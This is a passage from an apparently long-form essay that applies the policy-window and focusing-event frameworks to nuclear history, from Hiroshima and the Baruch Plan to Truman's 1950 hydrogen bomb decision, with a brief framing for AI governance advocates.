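# Focusing events and policy windows in nuclear history

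## What are focusing events and policy windows, and how can one tell whether preparation mattered?

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. A policy window is a short period, often just after such an event, when an issue has enough attention and political support for policy to change. Political scientists developed both ideas in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly by studying American domestic policy on health care, transport, earthquakes and oil spills.

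Nuclear weapons and nuclear power caused some of the best-known shocks of the twentieth century, from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 to the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. Some of these shocks led to new laws or treaties within months, and others led to very little. One explanation is preparation, meaning that people had organised or drafted proposals before the event. Whether this is true matters in practice to AI safety advocates, some of whom expect an incident short of catastrophe (a "warning shot") to move governments to act. Testing the explanation needs care, because after almost any reform one can find someone who already wanted it.

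### Three streams and a window

The usual starting point is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, who had interviewed people working on health care and transport policy in Washington. The book describes policymaking as three processes, or "streams", that run at the same time and largely independently of one another. Kingdon proposed this model in place of the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, the civil service draws up options and politicians pick the best one.

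In the problem stream, people come to see some conditions as problems and overlook the rest. A worsening statistic, a complaint about an existing programme or a disaster can draw officials' attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, relay Kingdon's view that even a major event may not hold that attention for long unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

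The policy stream is where solutions come from. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts propose ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and revise them, a process Kingdon called "softening". An idea tends to survive if it looks technically workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and might be accepted by the public and elected officials. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure campaigns and swings in the national mood, which affect whether people in power have a motive to act.

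Policy can change substantially when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a window. Most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention moves quickly from one issue to another while a workable solution may take years or decades to mature. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's line that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's account of why windows close. They can close when a crisis passes, a key official leaves, people think the problem has been fixed, or no single alternative emerges from debate. Some windows are predictable. Cairney cites Michael Howlett's quantitative study of Canadian politics, in which elections were the most frequent source of them.

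Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who invest time, money or reputation in a favoured solution and try to attach it to a problem when a window opens. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) says that they find an unmet need and a solution to suit it, take on the personal, political or financial risk of promoting that solution, and assemble a team. They may be ministers, civil servants, lobbyists or private citizens. How much one of them can achieve seems to depend on the size of the arena. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney collects cases from smaller arenas, such as the London congestion charge, in which one well-placed person influenced all three streams. Nuclear policy has often been a small arena because secrecy limited it to the few officials and scientists with clearances,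 so individuals may have had more influence there than in health care.

Getting an idea onto the agenda is a lesser achievement than changing policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as successful only if a government chooses it over competing alternatives and formally adopts it. This stricter standard is more useful for nuclear history, because intense public alarm often produced no law or treaty.

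Scholars have complained for years that their colleagues use Kingdon's vocabulary loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited his framework, but only 334 whose abstracts showed that they applied it. An earlier review had found that even scholars who applied the framework did not share definitions. Loose use is a danger here because a historian can describe nearly any reform, in hindsight, as a meeting of streams.

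### What makes an event focusing

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland limited the term to the first and gave it a definition with several parts.

The event must be relatively rare, and it must be sudden, which excludes problems that build up over months. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come. That possibility is especially important in nuclear history, because several of the famous shocks hurt few people or none. The actual or potential harm must fall on a definable place or on a "community of interest", meaning people who share something other than where they live, such as an occupation. This is why a plane crash gets more attention than the same number of deaths in scattered road accidents. Policymakers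 and the public must also learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", in Birkland's phrase.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows that an event can matter enormously without meeting the definition. Many commentators called it a focusing event, but DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, argued in *During Disaster* (2021) that it was not one, because it did not surprise experts, unfolded over months and had no particular location. It still dominated Congress's agenda.

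Focusing events help outsiders because officials and the public learn of them at the same time. In ordinary times, the agencies and companies that run a policy hear about its failures first, so they can fix a fault quietly or settle on a reassuring account before anyone else asks. When everybody hears about a disaster on the same day, those agencies and companies lose that head start. Reporters and legislators want explanations immediately, and groups that officials had ignored can argue that the harm would not have happened "if only" the government had adopted their proposal.

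Defenders of existing policy respond with issue containment, which means keeping the event from widening the debate. The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989 led to attempts both to widen the debate and to contain it. Birkland (2019) recalls in a conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, that environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often after the spill and named particular spills when they did. Oil industry witnesses appeared less often and preferred to discuss spills in general. Delay also favours the defenders, because the costs of a remedy become plainer as the alarm fades. Secrecy helps them even more, because outsiders cannot exploit an accident they have never heard of.

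Birkland uses the term *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which events will change the agenda. The qualification also avoids a circular argument, since if historians used the term only for events followed by policy change, "focusing events change policy" would be true by definition. A fair survey therefore has to include events that could plausibly have changed policy but did not. There may be many of them. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan suggesting that single events tend not to open windows, and that experience of a problem has to accumulate first. Similarly, Kingdon noticed that the transport experts who brought up air crashes did so in 1979, after two bad crashes within about a year.

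### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Some of the better evidence that organisation before a disaster makes a difference comes from outside nuclear policy. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (*Journal of Public Policy*, 1998) draws on testimony to the US Congress about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power. Birkland sorted the testimony into categories by fixed rules to compare which groups testified and which issues dominated as events occurred. Most events changed the dominant issues in their field, and some brought new groups into the debate. The pattern varied with the kind of event and the people already active in the field.

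Earthquakes and hurricanes both kill people and flatten towns, but of the two, only earthquakes had an organised coalition of experts. Scientists and engineers who already worked together on earthquake risk could use each new earthquake to argue for measures to reduce that risk. No comparable group was ready to argue for prevention after a hurricane, and the discussion tended to stay on relief for the stricken area.

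This partly supports the idea that prepared people matter, but hurricanes differ from earthquakes in other ways too. They come in a known season and forecasters can track them for days, so they may teach legislators less. Testimony is also a measure of attention and argument, rather than of adopted law. Birkland conceded in the 2019 paper that the statistical models in *After Disaster* measured how much the agenda grew around an event but did not account for the content of the discussion. In Birkland's account, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island also had less concrete results than oil spills did, in an arena that was already highly polarised.

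### Two hypotheses and three rivals

"Preparation" can mean two things. The prepared-advocates hypothesis is that what counts is people who organised before the event and have access, standing or a following they can use at once. The ready-proposals hypothesis is that what counts is a specific measure worked out in advance, such as a bill, a draft treaty or a set of guidelines. In a year without a focusing event, one should recruit and build relationships with officials if advocates matter most, or draft measures if proposals do.

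Ready proposals and organised advocates usually occur together, since organised advocates write proposals, so the informative cases are those with one but not the other. American law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 comes fairly close to a pure case of ready proposals. Many of the provisions of the USA Patriot Act, perhaps most, had been on the political right's wish list for years, as Birkland notes. Congress passed the Act within weeks. The commission of inquiry into the attacks was created more than a year later and reported in 2004, so its findings cannot have shaped the law. The case is not entirely pure, because the provisions' supporters also had allies in office. Cairney describes the opposite situation in Britain, where policymakers warmly embraced "prevention", the idea that public services should intervene earlier in people's lives, and then found that nobody had turned it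 into something definite enough to carry out.

There are exceptions to Kingdon's rule that a proposal must be ready. Cairney points to deep crises in which the old ideas and their proponents lose all authority, so the slow work of softening may no longer apply. A study of China found that a technically unworkable proposal could force major change because the bureaucracy had no routine way of dealing with it. Governments also import finished solutions from abroad, so a proposal that looks improvised in one capital may have been prepared over years by officials in another. This is an obvious possibility to check when studying treaties.

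Three other explanations compete with both kinds of preparation.

One is leaders' prior beliefs. A president who already feared nuclear war may read a crisis as a reason for restraint, while another may read the same crisis as proof that firmness works. In both cases, the event and the advocates did little to change the president's mind. Cairney and Zahariadis say policymakers' established beliefs can block major change, and presumably those beliefs can also speed up change that fits them.

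State interests are a second rival explanation, and probably the most serious one for nuclear weapons. A government may adopt a measure because it suits its military or economic position, and use the event as a convenient occasion. Kingdon based his picture of scattered power on domestic policy. In that picture, a president can raise a problem but must rely on others for a solution and for votes. Cairney and Zahariadis mention foreign policy as a possible exception. Much of nuclear policy is foreign and defence policy, so the framework may fit it less well.

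The third is the event itself. Its severity or vividness may decide the outcome, whether or not anyone prepared. DeLeo and colleagues list suddenness and severity among the conditions that make some events more influential than others. Setting can matter too. Birkland thinks the *Exxon Valdez* spill shocked Americans partly because it fouled Alaskan wilderness, and that the same oil in an industrial harbour would have seemed like more damage to an already damaged place. If such features decide the outcome, equally well-prepared advocates should succeed after a vivid event and fail after an obscure one.

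These explanations can all be partly right about the same case.

### Four questions for each event

To judge how much preparation contributed, one can put the same four questions to every case.

1. What existed before the event? A dated bill, draft or memorandum is good evidence. Recollections are much weaker, because a successful reform attracts people who remember having thought of it.

2. Who held it? A text in the files of a government agency, with no movement behind it, points toward ready proposals. A campaign or a circle of well-connected scientists with no agreed text points toward prepared advocates.

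3. How closely did the adopted policy match it? Shared wording or a shared mechanism counts for a lot, and a shared general direction for little. Some of the mismatch will come from the powers of the body that acts. After the school shootings of the 1990s Americans argued about guns, video games, parenting and school funding, while Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were things it could legislate on. The existence of a new law also settles less than one might think. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes.

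4. What would probably have happened without the event? Long deadlocks are helpful here. Legislation on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and the Oil Pollution Act passed in 1990, so it is hard to believe that the spill made no difference. Where a policy was already moving in the same direction, the event deserves less of the credit and may only have set the date.

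The answers also bear on the rival explanations. When a leader adopts a measure that no organised group had pressed for, prior beliefs become the likelier explanation. When governments accept only the parts of a proposal that require them to give up nothing, state interests are the likelier explanation. The fourth question always involves some guesswork, since nobody can rerun 1954 or 1986, and the famous nuclear events are too few and too different from one another for statistics to help. They can still support a judgment about each case and a rough sense of which explanation recurs.

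### Nuclear terms and a list of events

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that split further nuclei, and the chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei, and can be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Either kind can produce fallout, radioactive debris carried into the air by the explosion, which comes down as dust or in rain, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away.

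A power reactor uses the heat from a controlled chain reaction to make steam and generate electricity. It cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, but its fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape.

The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, when the Soviet Union was its ally. The two countries became rivals soon afterwards, and their rivalry, known as the Cold War, lasted until about 1990. Each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and, from around 1960, missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. They never fought each other openly, and most agreements to limit nuclear weapons then required both to consent.

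The main events, in order, are these:

- August 1945: the United States drops atomic bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- March 1954: an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, spreads fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.
- October 1957: the Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.
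- October 1962: the United States and the Soviet Union come close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.
- March 1979: a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melts down.
- Late 1983: American television broadcasts *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, and scientists publish the theory of "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet.
- April 1986: a reactor explodes at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine.

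Nuclear history also includes many near misses, which could have ended in a nuclear detonation, a nuclear war or a major release of radiation. In January 1961 a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and in September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist.

Of these events, Hiroshima and Chernobyl easily meet Birkland's definition. Sputnik injured no one and qualifies only because Americans saw future danger in it. *The Day After* was a scheduled broadcast, so it counts only under Kingdon's broader usage, as a symbol and, for President Reagan, who watched it, as a personal experience. In 2019 Birkland proposed dropping symbols and personal experiences from the term. Many of the near misses fail the last part of his definition because officials knew about them long before the public did.

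## Why did Hiroshima lead to civilian control at home but not to international control?

Nearly everyone outside a secret American project learned that atomic bombs existed when one destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Surveys made in the summer of 1946 showed that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb (Eberhart, 1947).

The bombing opened two policy windows. Congress had to decide who would run the laboratories, factories and weapons that the Army had controlled during the war, and governments had to decide whether any country should possess such weapons. Scientists campaigned on both questions. By August 1946 Congress had put atomic energy under a civilian commission, but the international talks ended in deadlock. International control needed Stalin's agreement as well as that of Congress and the president, who could settle the domestic question by themselves.

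### A ready bill that failed

The officials in charge of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, began planning for peacetime before the war ended. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, convened an Interim Committee of officials and scientific advisers. It drafted a law on atomic energy, which reached President Truman shortly after the fighting stopped. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* recounts that on 3 October he urged Congress to pass its version, the May-Johnson bill, quickly. The bill gave a new commission sweeping powers and set penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, testified for it, as did two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant.

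Eight weeks after Hiroshima, a complete bill was before Congress and had the president's support. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb turned against the bill. Researchers at the project's laboratory in Chicago and its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had tolerated military control in wartime and now wanted to discuss their work freely again. Some senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings.

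The opponents formed associations, raised money, and gave interviews and radio talks. Their campaign became known as the atomic scientists' movement. Between October and December, about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period written with AI governance in mind, quotes the historian Jessica Wang, who credits them with influence well beyond their numbers. They were also lucky that Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held up the bill with a procedural manoeuvre. Truman withdrew his support for it by the end of the year.

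Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then secured a special Senate committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. On 20 December, after daily hearings, he introduced a substitute bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, Groves thought the bill had weak security provisions and too little military presence. He also opposed civilian custody of the weapons, and he wanted commissioners to serve part-time because he thought that would attract more eminent people.

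Groves's side gained ground in February 1946, when newspapers reported that Soviet spies in Canada had obtained atomic information. Zaidi and Dafoe write that support for the May-Johnson bill rose and that Truman declined to back civilian control at that point. They think Groves may have leaked the story, although someone in the FBI or the Justice Department could also have done it. The Senate still passed the McMahon bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

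### What the scientists won and lost

The scientists won on civilian authority. The Army had to hand over its atomic work to a commission of five full-time civilians. The military got a liaison committee that could advise on military applications, but the commission made the final decisions (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study written for Congress).

They did much worse on secrecy. The Act created a category of "restricted data", mainly information about weapons and fissionable materials (those that can sustain a chain reaction). Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States or help a foreign country faced criminal punishment. The Act also barred exchanging information with foreign countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Even Britain, which had a secret wartime promise of continued collaboration, could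 no longer receive the help it believed it was owed.

This history does not support the ready-proposals hypothesis in its strict form. The bill that won was introduced eleven weeks after Truman endorsed the one that lost, despite Kingdon's warning about starting from scratch. The later bill probably succeeded partly because the window could not close while the Army was still running a large and dangerous enterprise under wartime arrangements that Congress had to replace. Blocking a bill also takes less preparation than passing one. Much of the original scheme survived, because McMahon kept the government monopoly and the powerful commission. The argument had mostly been about the military's role and how much to keep secret.

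The scientists were only partly prepared to act as advocates. They had no public organisation before August 1945, and secrecy rules would have made one impossible. But they had a network of colleagues and more standing with the public than any other group, and they had argued privately for more than a year about what the bomb would do to international relations.

### From Bohr's appeals to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

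The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took that argument to heads of government. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control before the bomb was finished. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but made no specific proposals on inspection, raw materials or existing plants. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens, and Roosevelt came to consider him a possible security risk. In September 1944 Bush and Conant advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested international inspections.

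The best-known warning came in June 1945 from a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck. The Franck Report told the government that it could not keep the bomb secret for long and that an arms race would follow. The report urged a demonstration in an uninhabited place before any attack on Japan. Its forecast of a Soviet bomb within a few years proved far more accurate than Groves's usual estimate of twenty years.

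On the day of the bombing, there were warnings and a general principle, but no proposal a diplomat could have presented. Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for much of this, since very few people were allowed to think about the subject and most of them were busy ending the war. The lack of detail soon caused confusion. When Stimson proposed an atomic agreement with the Soviet Union at a Cabinet meeting in September, some attendees thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

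As Time's *Heads Up* reported, Truman's message to Congress asked for both a domestic commission and immediate negotiations on international control. The United States, Britain and Canada agreed in November to take the matter to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in Moscow in December. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. The commission was to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect countries that complied from those that cheated.

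The Americans still had to work out what to propose there. Bush had outlined a plan in stages, which began with sharing science and ended with converting American bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants for a more detailed plan. The board's chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Oppenheimer taught the other members the physics and did much of the drafting.

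The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, released in March 1946, started from the fact that making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve the same steps for most of the way from the mine to the finished product. If nations ran these steps themselves and promised not to build weapons, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. That would take a great many highly trained inspectors, doing police work that good scientists would avoid. Countries would also continue to suspect one another, and might start secret programmes for that reason alone.

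The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and operate everything dangerous, including uranium mines, refineries and the reactors that make plutonium. A country that ran its own uranium mine would be in violation, whatever it meant to do with the ore. Nations could still do research and run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by adding another form of the same element to make it useless for weapons. Other scientists criticised denaturing almost at once, and it proved unsound.

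The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no single country would have all of them if the system collapsed. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the plants on its territory would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond. The United States would give up its information, plants and bombs in stages, but no date was set for it to stop making bombs.

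### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan at the UN. Baruch refused to act as a "messenger boy" for other people's work and made several changes to the plan.

- **Sanctions:** countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could mean war.
- **The veto:** each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block its decisions, but no member could use this veto to protect a violator of the atomic agreement.
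- **Ownership:** private companies could do the mining and refining, under the Authority's supervision.
- **Order of steps:** the process would begin with a survey of raw materials, which would open Soviet resources to foreigners before the Americans had given up much.

The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed the sanctions as unworkable. They thought their own plan would warn other countries in time for them to react, and that nobody could offer more security than that. Baruch got Truman's approval for the sanctions anyway and presented his plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946.

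Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Committees would then study how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have disarmed before any inspections began. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt the Soviet government expected anyone to accept this.

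In July the Americans exploded atomic bombs in a naval test at Bikini, and Gromyko rejected their proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. A UN committee of scientists reported in the autumn that it found no technical reason why control could not work, but it did not address whether control was politically feasible. At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so it could not pass without Soviet support. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

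### What Americans told pollsters

American opinion was confused and gave Baruch little reason to compromise. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) printed many of the results from late 1945, and Time later reported a Gallup figure from May 1946. Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' own words.

| Date | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Whether to share the secret of the bomb with other countries | About 70% against | Zaidi and Dafoe |
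| October 1945 | Control through the UN Security Council | 17% in favour | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| October 1945 | Whether the major powers and other countries should "agree that atomic bombs should never be used as a war weapon" | 67% in favour | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| Released 20 October 1945 | "The most important problem facing the country during the next year" | 2% named control of the bomb, 42% jobs | Jackson |
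| May 1946 | Whether the United States should go on making atomic bombs | 61% in favour | Time |
| Summer 1946 | Whether the UN should control the bomb | "Overwhelmingly opposed", in the words of the survey report | Eberhart |

Public support for international control depended a good deal on how the question was worded. Wu cites a State Department finding that support fell whenever a question also mentioned bomb secrets. Eberhart found that most people who opposed UN control took it to mean giving the secret away to foreigners, although most of them had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. Almost everybody had noticed Hiroshima, but very few were following the negotiations. Half said they were not worried about the bomb at all (one explained, "I let the government worry about it"), and a third could not say what the UN was for.

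### Why the negotiations failed

Baruch is easy to blame. His stand on the veto let the Soviet Union object on a matter of UN principle and say less about inspection. It also achieved very little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no voting rule would settle that. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote, but the Americans did not explore the offer. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made a more serious criticism. He argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to proceed.

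Still, the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would probably have failed too. It also left the bombs in American hands until late in the process, and it would have put foreigners in charge of mines and reactors inside the Soviet Union. When *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, first attacked the Baruch Plan in detail, it focused on the plan's stages and asked why the Americans should keep making bombs through most of them.

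The evidence about Stalin is stronger than it was in 1972, when Wu had to treat Soviet reasoning as largely unknown. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on later histories, conclude that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945 and unlikely to accept any form of control. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and did not seem to fear an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. That is a recollection, but it matches what the Soviet government was doing at the time.

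The United States was also reluctant to give up the bomb. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and the country was relying on the bomb to replace them. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Zaidi and Dafoe think his administration had by then lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. It is hard to say whether the Americans would have given up their bombs if Stalin had accepted inspection, because he never did.

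Secrecy made international control harder to achieve. Bush and Conant expected a Soviet bomb in three or four years, but Groves controlled the information and his much longer estimate carried more weight, so officials thought they had time to hold out for their own terms. They also overestimated the American stockpile. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. The Soviet delegate to the UN's scientific committee dismissed its conclusions as resting on "limited and incomplete" information, most of which had come from the Americans.

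Of these explanations, the conflict between the two governments' security interests seems the strongest, and a better negotiator would not have removed it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have looked to Soviet leaders like a survey of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

Better preparation might have helped a little. In the ten months between Hiroshima and Baruch's speech, the spy scandal and quarrels over Eastern Europe and Iran used up much of the goodwill left from the war. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 the scientists put far more energy into civilian control at home than into examining the American plans for the UN, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. But a finished plan in August 1945 would have reached Stalin in the same month that he committed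 to building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list much larger differences that might have changed the result, such as equal military strength on both sides or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945.

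## Why did the Soviet bomb of 1949 and Sputnik speed up the arms race?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and kept the test secret because its leaders did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work (Burr, 2009). Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris on its filters. This was the 112th alert from a detection network that had begun routine operation that spring, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. On 20 September, CIA analysts repeated their view that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

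The Soviet leaders were right to worry. Within four months Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and by April 1950 his officials had written a plan for a huge military build-up. Policy windows help people who already have a proposal ready, and in 1949 the best-organised group wanted a bigger weapon.

### The campaign for the "Super"

Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for the detection network to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". On 5 October he urged his fellow commissioners to make an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, with as much money and talent as the first atomic bomb had taken. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon argued for the same thing, as did Senator Brien McMahon, whose bill had secured civilian control of atomic energy three years earlier. By mid-October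 they had made contact with one another and were lobbying the Pentagon. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the campaign in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

The idea of a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", was already seven years old when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. McMahon described its history in a letter to Truman, printed in the State Department's historical series as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. Teller, Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe had made the first calculations in 1942, and the Atomic Energy Commission's programme aimed to produce a Super by about 1958. McMahon wanted to cut the planned eight years to two. The Soviet test gave supporters of the existing programme a strong argument for speeding it up.

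Nobody had a workable design for the hydrogen bomb when Truman decided to pursue it. According to a history Bethe wrote in 1952, described in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) article, nearly every important assumption about the weapon proved wrong within months of the decision. The design that eventually worked came from later, partly accidental discoveries. The campaigners had a goal, a rough cost and powerful friends, so the case is a better example of prepared advocates than of a ready proposal.

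### The case against it

Strauss asked for the opinion of the Commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of its members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. In their report to the Commission, they recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, but none of them endorsed a high-priority effort on the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

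The committee put the odds of success within five years at better than even, but said only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once a fission bomb could ignite the hydrogen fuel, designers could make the explosion as large as they wanted by adding more fuel. One bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians.

The members disagreed about what to do. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They argued that American work would not deter a Soviet programme, that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super, and that the United States could limit warfare by its example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States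 invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Even without inspectors, they wrote, other countries could probably detect a test.

The five commissioners split three to two. In the memorandum that the chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent to Truman, he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the weapon at that time. Smyth added that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

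McMahon found an inconsistency in the case against the Super, whose opponents called it uniquely terrible but also said ordinary atomic bombs could do its work. By his figures, it would take about 143 fission bombs to destroy the thousand square miles that one large Super could. He saw no moral difference between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He dismissed the Fermi and Rabi pledge as "a mere paper pledge" and doubted that distant instruments could identify a hydrogen explosion, although the blast itself would be easy to detect.

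### Why the case against it lost

On 19 November Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. Separately, he received a memorandum of 23 November in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the memorandum made good sense. The three advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when told that they could, he said there was no choice.

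That afternoon's announcement was deliberately mild. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, said he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop it.

Bundy thinks secrecy badly hurt opponents of the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee obeyed an instruction to say nothing about its recommendations, and Rabi later regretted that it had left the lobbying to the other side. Even George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner and an opponent of the weapon, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Unlike in 1945, no public campaigners took up the scientists' case. Truman wanted the debate kept secret, and he hurried the decision in January because newspapers had begun to discuss it.

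The opponents also had no finished alternative. Acheson talked at length with Oppenheimer and Conant, but neither gave him a solid reason to think American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back. Fermi and Rabi's proposal offered a better answer, because it required something in return for American restraint and did not depend on inspectors inside the Soviet Union. With more work it could have become a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Nobody asked the two physicists to develop it, the officials assisting Truman's three advisers never studied it, and Bundy found no evidence that Acheson did. Oppenheimer thought any control plan weaker than the existing American one would cause too much argument to win approval in time.

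A better draft might still have failed. By late 1949 the Communists had won the civil war in China, the Soviet blockade of Berlin was recent, and Truman had more critics on the right than on the left. Arneson, Acheson's aide for atomic energy, told a Truman Library interviewer that the four State Department officials who worked on the question all thought there "really wasn't any choice". Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union four days before the decision. His confession came too late to influence Truman, but it would have made a decision to wait much harder to defend.

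The United States may not have needed to hurry. It exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, and the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed within a year. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York, who compared the two programmes and concluded that the Americans could have waited for that Soviet test and still matched it in time. Bundy accepts the technical argument but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of appearing to fall behind.

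### NSC-68 and the Korean War

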